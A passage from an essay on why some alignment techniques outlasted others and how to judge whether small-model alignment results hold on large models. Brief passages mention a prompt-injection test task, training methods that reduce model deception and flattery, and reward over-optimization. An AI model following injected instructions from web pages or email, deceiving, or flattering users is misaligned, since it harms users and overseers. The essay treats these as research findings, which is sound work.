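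RLHF also lasted in large part because developers could replace its parts one at a time. A better optimizer or a better reward did not make the other parts unnecessary. FUDGE and PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) were just as modular. Yang and Klein list as advantages of FUDGE that a user can swap in a larger base model with the same vocabulary and combine classifiers by adding their log-probabilities. But the obvious upgrade to FUDGE was a base model that followed instructions, which removed the need for the classifier.

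### Displaced but not extinct

A technique's survival depended partly on what it was used for. PPLM fell out of use, but the method behind it, editing activations, found a new use in activation steering. Anthropic has used it to test its own models, a task for which no alternative takes fewer resources.

At least three of the six displaced techniques, including PPLM, later found new uses as research methods. Researchers used the arithmetic of DExperts to transfer fine-tuning between models, and CTRL's labels to mark good and bad training text. These techniques fell out of use only for their original tasks.

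This suggests sorting the table by whether a better model now does the technique's job. The displaced techniques controlled tone and topic or reduced insults and repetition, which a better model does when asked or by default. The surviving techniques either helped produce the better model or do what a request cannot, such as stop a determined user or pick the best of several attempts. I think this distinction explains more than any one of the seven predictors, but it is also the easiest to fit after the fact.

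### Who had the models

Perhaps none of these properties mattered much, and techniques survived mainly because the institutions that developed them had large models to train. RLHF for language models came from OpenAI and context distillation from Anthropic. PPLM came from Uber AI with partners at Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, GeDi and CTRL from Salesforce, FUDGE from Berkeley, and DExperts from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

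Whether researchers could train the largest models affected which techniques they invented. Liu and colleagues proposed DExperts partly because, they wrote, fine-tuning or retraining the largest models was becoming computationally infeasible for most researchers. Krause and colleagues offered GeDi as a less compute-intensive alternative to fine-tuning large models. Both methods steer a large model while it generates text, without training it. The companies that built the products could train their own models, so they didn't need such methods.

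The surviving techniques also had developers who could keep funding them after a poor result. RLHF had mixed results when it was first applied to GPT-2, and OpenAI funded two more attempts, each on a larger scale. PPLM, which came from Uber, didn't get three attempts. The table might look different if Uber had owned GPT-3 and OpenAI had had a university department's budget.

I suspect that money and access to models partly explain which techniques survived, but not the main outline. Salesforce could train its own model, CTRL, which in 2019 was slightly larger than the largest GPT-2, but its control codes were still displaced. DeepMind had full access to its models and tested PPLM on one with 1.4 billion parameters, so at least one large laboratory knew the method well. Companies also adopt outsiders' ideas when they are useful. DPO came from Stanford, and much of the industry replaced OpenAI's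 PPO with an algorithm from DeepSeek. Money and access explain why RLHF got a second chance, but not why the second attempt worked, or why a plain-sentence prompt beat FUDGE in an experiment by two Carnegie Mellon researchers who had no product to defend.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives a more general account of why ideas win, in which an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The paper's main example is deep learning. Most of its algorithms existed decades before it caught on, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications it needs. Graphics chips, built for games, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor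 cores and four graphics chips.

The hardware lottery is more useful for distinguishing the cases in the table when it includes software, as Hooker's definition does. Hardware alone can't distinguish them, because PPLM, CTRL and RLHF all ran transformers on the same kinds of chips. PPLM needs backward passes while it generates text, whereas a system that serves a chatbot normally needs only forward passes. FUDGE and DExperts need logits, which commercial interfaces restricted. Prompting needs only a text box, so it had already prevailed among customers of paid interfaces before anyone compared the quality of the output.

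*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the lottery has benefits as well as harms, because concentrating on what current machines do well can speed up progress. If everyone had kept refining gradient methods for GPT-2, instruction tuning might have arrived later. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it, and can write algorithms for machines that don't exist yet. This objection is stronger for interfaces, because a company can change them in weeks. OpenAI added constrained decoding when customers wanted reliable JSON, and it could have offered logits if customers had wanted them as much for controlling tone.

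The hardest problem is that, as Hooker concedes, it is difficult to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For weighted decoding there is at least a partial answer, because Ashok and Póczos had open models and full access to the logits, and prompting still did better on style.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers an explanation that relies less on chance. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that use growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs won by deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and speech recognition moved from hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistics. Sutton argues that building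 in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying, but progress eventually plateaus. The two methods that seem to scale without limit are search and learning.

The lesson that search and learning scale better than built-in human knowledge only partly explains which techniques survived. It fits best-of-n, which is search, and RLHF, which is learning, and PPLM's topic control did use a manually written word list. But PPLM is also a search, and one that uses a lot of compute. Under stronger optimization, its text soon degrades, while best-of-n keeps improving for much longer. CTRL fits the lesson badly, since it learned at scale from labels that already came with the text and was still displaced. PALMS fits worse, since its eighty carefully written answers are a very clear case of built-in human knowledge, and they worked best in the largest model.

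A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into the design of the network and the labels on the training data. He wanted people to count everything a solution required, including that work. The history of alignment supports him on this point. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts, and developers now write constitutions and rubrics. Sutton's examples also have a goal that everyone agrees on, such as checkmate, but search can't discover what people want from an assistant unless someone supplies information about it.

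*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) objects more broadly to the popular reading of Sutton as "Scale Is All You Need", arguing that more data and computation aren't enough by themselves. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, discusses a later essay by Hooker on the limits of scaling and gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This is more an objection to measuring scale by parameter count than to Sutton's argument, because a small model can be trained with a great deal of computation. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialized models for structured data, argues that most of this debate has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations, which seems a fair criticism. Sutton's lesson describes chess well but fits alignment only roughly, since the alignment methods that lasted combined a lot of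 computation with an easy way for people to say what they wanted.

### Thirteen cases and hindsight

Thirteen cases provide only limited evidence. On the cost predictor, five of seven techniques in one group survived, against two of six in the other. If survival had nothing to do with cost, assigning the seven survivors at random would produce a split at least that favorable about one time in five. All five general techniques survived, which would happen by chance only about one time in sixty, but that figure depends on how the techniques are labeled. Best-of-n is general or narrow depending on its scorer, and counting it as narrow raises the probability to one in twenty. Counting PALMS as narrow too, since each run teaches one set of values, raises it to one in eight.

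Even these odds are too favorable, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent. GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts all addressed the same problem as PPLM and were displaced by the same competing approach. The odds also don't correct for hindsight, since someone who already knows the outcomes can try predictors until one fits. A fair test would have required assigning the labels in 2021, before instruction-following models were common.

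The table is biased toward techniques people remember, either as successes or as well-known methods that successes replaced. It omits RLHF variants that failed inside a company in 2020 and steering papers that nobody cited. If many techniques that could express any instruction also failed unnoticed, the best predictor here is much weaker than it looks.

Finally, some techniques may be misclassified, because a firm could be using something very like DExperts today without outsiders knowing. If even two of the six displaced techniques had actually survived, there would be nine survivors and only four failures to explain.

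## How to judge an alignment claim made on small models

Thirteen techniques are too few to show whether the next small-model result will hold on a large model. Researchers have also tested this more directly, by repeating a measurement at several model sizes or forecasting a long training run from its early stages. Some findings carried over almost unchanged, and others reversed.

### Why larger models repeated more superstitions

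*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that larger base models were generally less truthful on questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and the similar open family GPT-Neo/J on 817 of these questions, covering subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The largest GPT-Neo/J was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, but it was still truthful on only 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person.

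Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods. A base model learns to write what people write, including their superstitions, and a larger model learns this better.

The trend had two other possible explanations. Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased part of the test against that model. Small models may also have scored well by giving uninformative answers. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although nobody had filtered the questions against it. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where uninformative answers weren't possible. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation therefore probably explains much of the trend.

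Lin and colleagues predicted that making GPT-3 five times larger would not make it much more truthful, but that prompting and fine-tuning would, and that prompting would help larger models more. Later results supported this. When Askell and colleagues distilled their helpful-assistant prompt into their models, the larger ones seemed to become slightly more truthful than the smaller ones. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF raised large models' truthfulness scores, and that the gain grew with size. Extending the 2021 trend to trained assistants would therefore have predicted the wrong direction.

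Askell and colleagues also found that a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples helped much more than their own prompt. They concluded that the phenomenon was "not a difficult alignment challenge on its own".

### Trends that turned around

Inverse scaling is a decline in performance as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes of up to $100,000 for examples and drew 99 submissions. The organizers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. Eleven tasks won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

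People find the winning tasks easy. One asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" for "priors", and larger models more often corrected the spelling. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they memorized in training and less on the prompt. They attribute failures on other tasks to bad reasoning in the training data, worked examples that are correct but misleading, or an easier task that resembles the real one.

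*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the original comparison. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell as the models grew and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout.

Their tentative explanation is that medium-sized models are good enough to solve the wrong task. One of the contest tasks inserts the word "not" into ordinary questions. Small models score at about chance. Medium-sized models can answer the original question, but they answer as if the "not" weren't there, so they score below chance. Large enough models take the "not" into account and answer correctly.

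The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model still did no better than the smallest one, and on the negated questions even the best model was close to chance. But adding a single worked example to the prompt ended the decline on all four remaining tasks. So a failure that grows with model size can have a simple fix, though it may not work on a small model.

Performance that improves with model size can also start to decline in larger models. This happened in one contest task, where the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, and that text contained one. Tests that stopped at medium-sized models would have been falsely reassuring. Ignoring such instructions matters because developers now let models read web pages and email written by strangers.

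Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 per cent, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 per cent. A search through many problems will find some that fit this pattern by chance, but the decline appeared within several model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, so reasoning length is another kind of scale to check, along with parameter count.

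### Improvements that did not leave home

A result can also fail to transfer between two models of the same size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind these language models. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped tended to be minor, to need more parameters or time, or to come from the codebase the researchers were using. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

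The baseline had 223 million parameters throughout, so these failures are not evidence about the effect of model size. They suggest that an improvement can depend on the code and settings its inventors used. The same may be true of an alignment method that only one team has tested.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications against an unmodified baseline and compared model sizes. They trained the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times, changing only the random seed, and its average accuracy on 12 tests ranged from 48.2 to 48.5 per cent. Six modifications appeared to beat the baseline by more than this variation. Only two still did after a correction for the number of comparisons, and all three attempts to train one of those two at 3 billion parameters failed.

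All the models that finished training at 3 billion parameters kept the direction of the effect seen at the smaller size. But among the helpful changes, the ranking at the smaller size did not predict the ranking at 3 billion (the correlation was −0.27), so a small model could show that a change helped but not which change helped most.

Even the better of the two survivors may owe its gain of 0.9 percentage points to chance. A direct comparison of its three runs with the baseline's three gives a p-value of 0.0053, but multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of comparisons gives 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Many alignment papers report only one training run per method, so they cannot estimate how much results vary between runs.

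The results also depended on the measure used. One change to the attention mechanism made the model only 2.4 per cent worse at predicting text but lowered its test accuracy by 16 percentage points.

### Where small runs predicted large ones

The effects of changes to the training data seem to transfer from small models to large ones better than the effects of changes to the network. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low prediction error also gave one to models with 760 million parameters. On most tests the datasets did, even when the small models had only 57 million parameters and used 175 times less compute.

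This held on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance. Prediction error can reflect a small shift in the probability of the right answer before the shift is large enough to change the model's answer. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that these small models were useless for the purpose.

The match was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the small models had 40 million parameters. Small models were also less reliable when Khaddaj and colleagues used them to choose training data for a large model. The benefit began to shrink when the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's, although the chosen data still beat a random selection.

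The "large" models here are only about half the size of the largest GPT-2, because that was what an academic budget allowed. The experiment also measures how well models predict text, while alignment researchers want to know how they behave. Its results are good evidence for comparing data filters on small models, but weaker evidence for how a commercial assistant will act after months of further training. In OpenAI's test of stories about well-behaved AI, gains on multiple-choice questions mostly did not extend to realistic tasks.

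Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to forecast long reinforcement learning runs. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and fitted the pass rate R on new problems after C GPU-hours to the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

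The method that improves fastest may not have the highest ceiling. Suppose two methods both start at 20 per cent, with B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a C_mid of 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the fast method leads by 35 to 28 per cent, but the slow one catches up at 8,000 and leads from then on. Khatri and colleagues report that some real methods that look better on a small compute budget also fall behind on a large one.

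For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Many popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly a run approached its performance ceiling, but using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, a seemingly minor detail, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

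These forecasts extended a run by a factor of two or three, and only stable methods followed their curves. Each curve describes a model of one size, so it cannot predict how the method would affect a larger model. The curve may not suit RLHF, because it can only rise towards its ceiling. When Gao and colleagues optimized models against a learned reward, the true score rose and then fell.

### From 4 billion parameters to Claude

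Anthropic tried a small-model alignment method on a commercial model in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The arrangement stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The score was the share of the performance gap that training recovered:

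(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and a student trained with correct labels 80 per cent, the score is 0.75, because the student gained 15 of the possible 20 points over the teacher. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

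The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method. The full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, points instead to a method that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method apparently never had this test. The method that failed prompts the strong model for its preference between two replies, in several wordings and orders, and uses the answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. On the production data, Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too simply.

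The trial is therefore a warning about transfer in general more than about size. The data, the training system and the model family all changed at once, and the researchers tried only one idea. Some of the agents' methods had already done poorly without a change in model size. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and another made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues also point out that small models can make good ideas look bad. In their experiments, methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were not capable enough, but these methods might work on larger models. FLAN's failure at 8 billion parameters could have misled researchers in the same way.

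*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had more success. Agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten, the chosen method also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, on a test the agents had never seen. This was possibly because the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per problem at once. When they optimized for only one, the result did not generalize.

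The side effects are less clear. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their samples were so small that a method could pass despite a drop of just under about 11 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method that makes a model more honest but worse at doing what people ask may not be worth using.

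In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 aligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 tested its ideas on the large model itself, so the result is not evidence that techniques transfer from small models.

### The largest models or many small ones

Some researchers prefer to work on the most capable models they can get. Askell and colleagues argued in 2021 that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so." They thought alignment researchers had such an excuse only until highly capable, general-purpose models existed. The same year, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related case for practising alignment on large models that might already outperform people at particular tasks.

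The strongest reason for testing alignment methods on large models is that a small model may not have the problem or be able to use the solution. Askell and colleagues warn that methods like their prompt, which reduced toxicity most in large models, may be harder to evaluate on small ones. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a benchmark, yet become dangerous in their successors. Other failures, they add, may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

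The first argument for small models is that they take less compute. The compute needed to train one of Khaddaj and colleagues' 760-million-parameter models could train 175 models with 57 million parameters. With that many runs, a researcher can change one thing at a time and repeat each run with several seeds to find out whether a result is noise. Wen and colleagues chose their small models partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Few teams could repeat a run of 100,000 GPU-hours to check it, and Khatri and colleagues say that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community."

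Small models are also better for studying causes. To learn whether a behavior comes from particular training data, researchers need to train one model with that data and another without it, which is rarely affordable at commercial scale. Korbak and colleagues could test when in training to start marking bad text only because their models were the size of the smallest GPT-2. Outsiders have full access to small open models, but not to models behind a commercial interface.

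The two positions differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Askell and colleagues also tested small models, and Bai and colleagues could see the alignment tax reverse only because they did too. Experiments on small models are a good way to find promising methods and explain how they work, but a claim that a method will help a commercial model still needs a test on a similar model.

### Two lines that cross

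A careful test at one model size can lead a researcher to choose the wrong method. Suppose a researcher compares a new technique with plain prompting by measuring how many points each adds to a safety score.

| Parameters | Gain from the technique | Gain from prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 5 |

At 1 billion parameters the technique is twice as good. At 10 billion, prompting is more than twice as good. To find where they cross, let L be the logarithm, to base 10, of the size in billions of parameters, so that L is 0 at 1 billion and 1 at 10 billion. If the gains follow straight lines between those sizes, they are

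technique: 4 − 2L

prompting: 2 + 3L

These are equal at L = 0.4, or about 2.5 billion parameters. A paper that tested only the 1-billion-parameter model could report its results correctly and still mislead readers who use a larger one.

Testing a second small model would have helped. The technique's lead shrinks from 6 points at 100 million parameters to 2 points at 1 billion. If it keeps falling by 4 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, it reaches zero at about 3.2 billion, so the two small-model results together predict the correct winner at 10 billion.

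But the forecast could easily be wrong. If noise had changed the two leads to 5 and 3 points, the same calculation would put the crossing at about 32 billion parameters and give the wrong winner at 10 billion. The trend might also bend, as it did in the inverse scaling tasks.

### What to ask of a paper

A reader can start by checking how many model sizes were tested. A single size shows no trend, and it takes at least three to check whether a trend is straight. The gap in size between the tested models and the model the reader cares about matters as much as the number of sizes. Chen and colleagues showed that their methods survived an increase in model size of up to 4.7 times, which is little help in judging a hundredfold increase. The runs at each size also need repeating, because a slope drawn through two noisy points can be wrong in either direction.

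An alignment claim made on small models should be judged by how the technique's advantage over the best simple alternative changes with model size. A technique's benefit can grow with size and still fall behind that of prompting, if prompting improves faster. The comparison should therefore include a plain request to a model that follows instructions, and both methods should get the same number of attempts per answer. When PPLM outperformed reinforcement learning in 2019, the comparison included no such request and gave the two methods different numbers of attempts.

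Every score also depends on a judge, whether a person, a program or another model. If the judge, or something closely related to it, also supplied the training signal, a high score may reflect a mistake that the judge and the trained model share. An independent judge can still measure the wrong thing. TruthfulQA's main score gives credit for declining to answer, and only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the human baseline's. Lin and colleagues trained an automatic judge that agreed with human verdicts 90 to 96 per cent of the time on models it had not seen. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between two methods, but a gap of two or three points could come from the judge's errors.

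A paper can easily understate a method's drawbacks. A full account covers the extra computation per answer, the abilities the model loses and the number of methods the researchers tried before reporting one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each of their headline scores is the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates those scores. Testing again on data that wasn't used to make the choice removes most of this bias. The paper should also report how much ability the model loses, with margins of error, since "no significant decline" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

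It is hardest to judge how a more capable model would change the result. It might do the task when simply asked, making the method unnecessary, as happened with sentiment steering. It might respond to training that has no effect on a small model, as happened with truthfulness. Or it might overcome the method. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter worked at 7 billion parameters, but a much more capable model might infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data.
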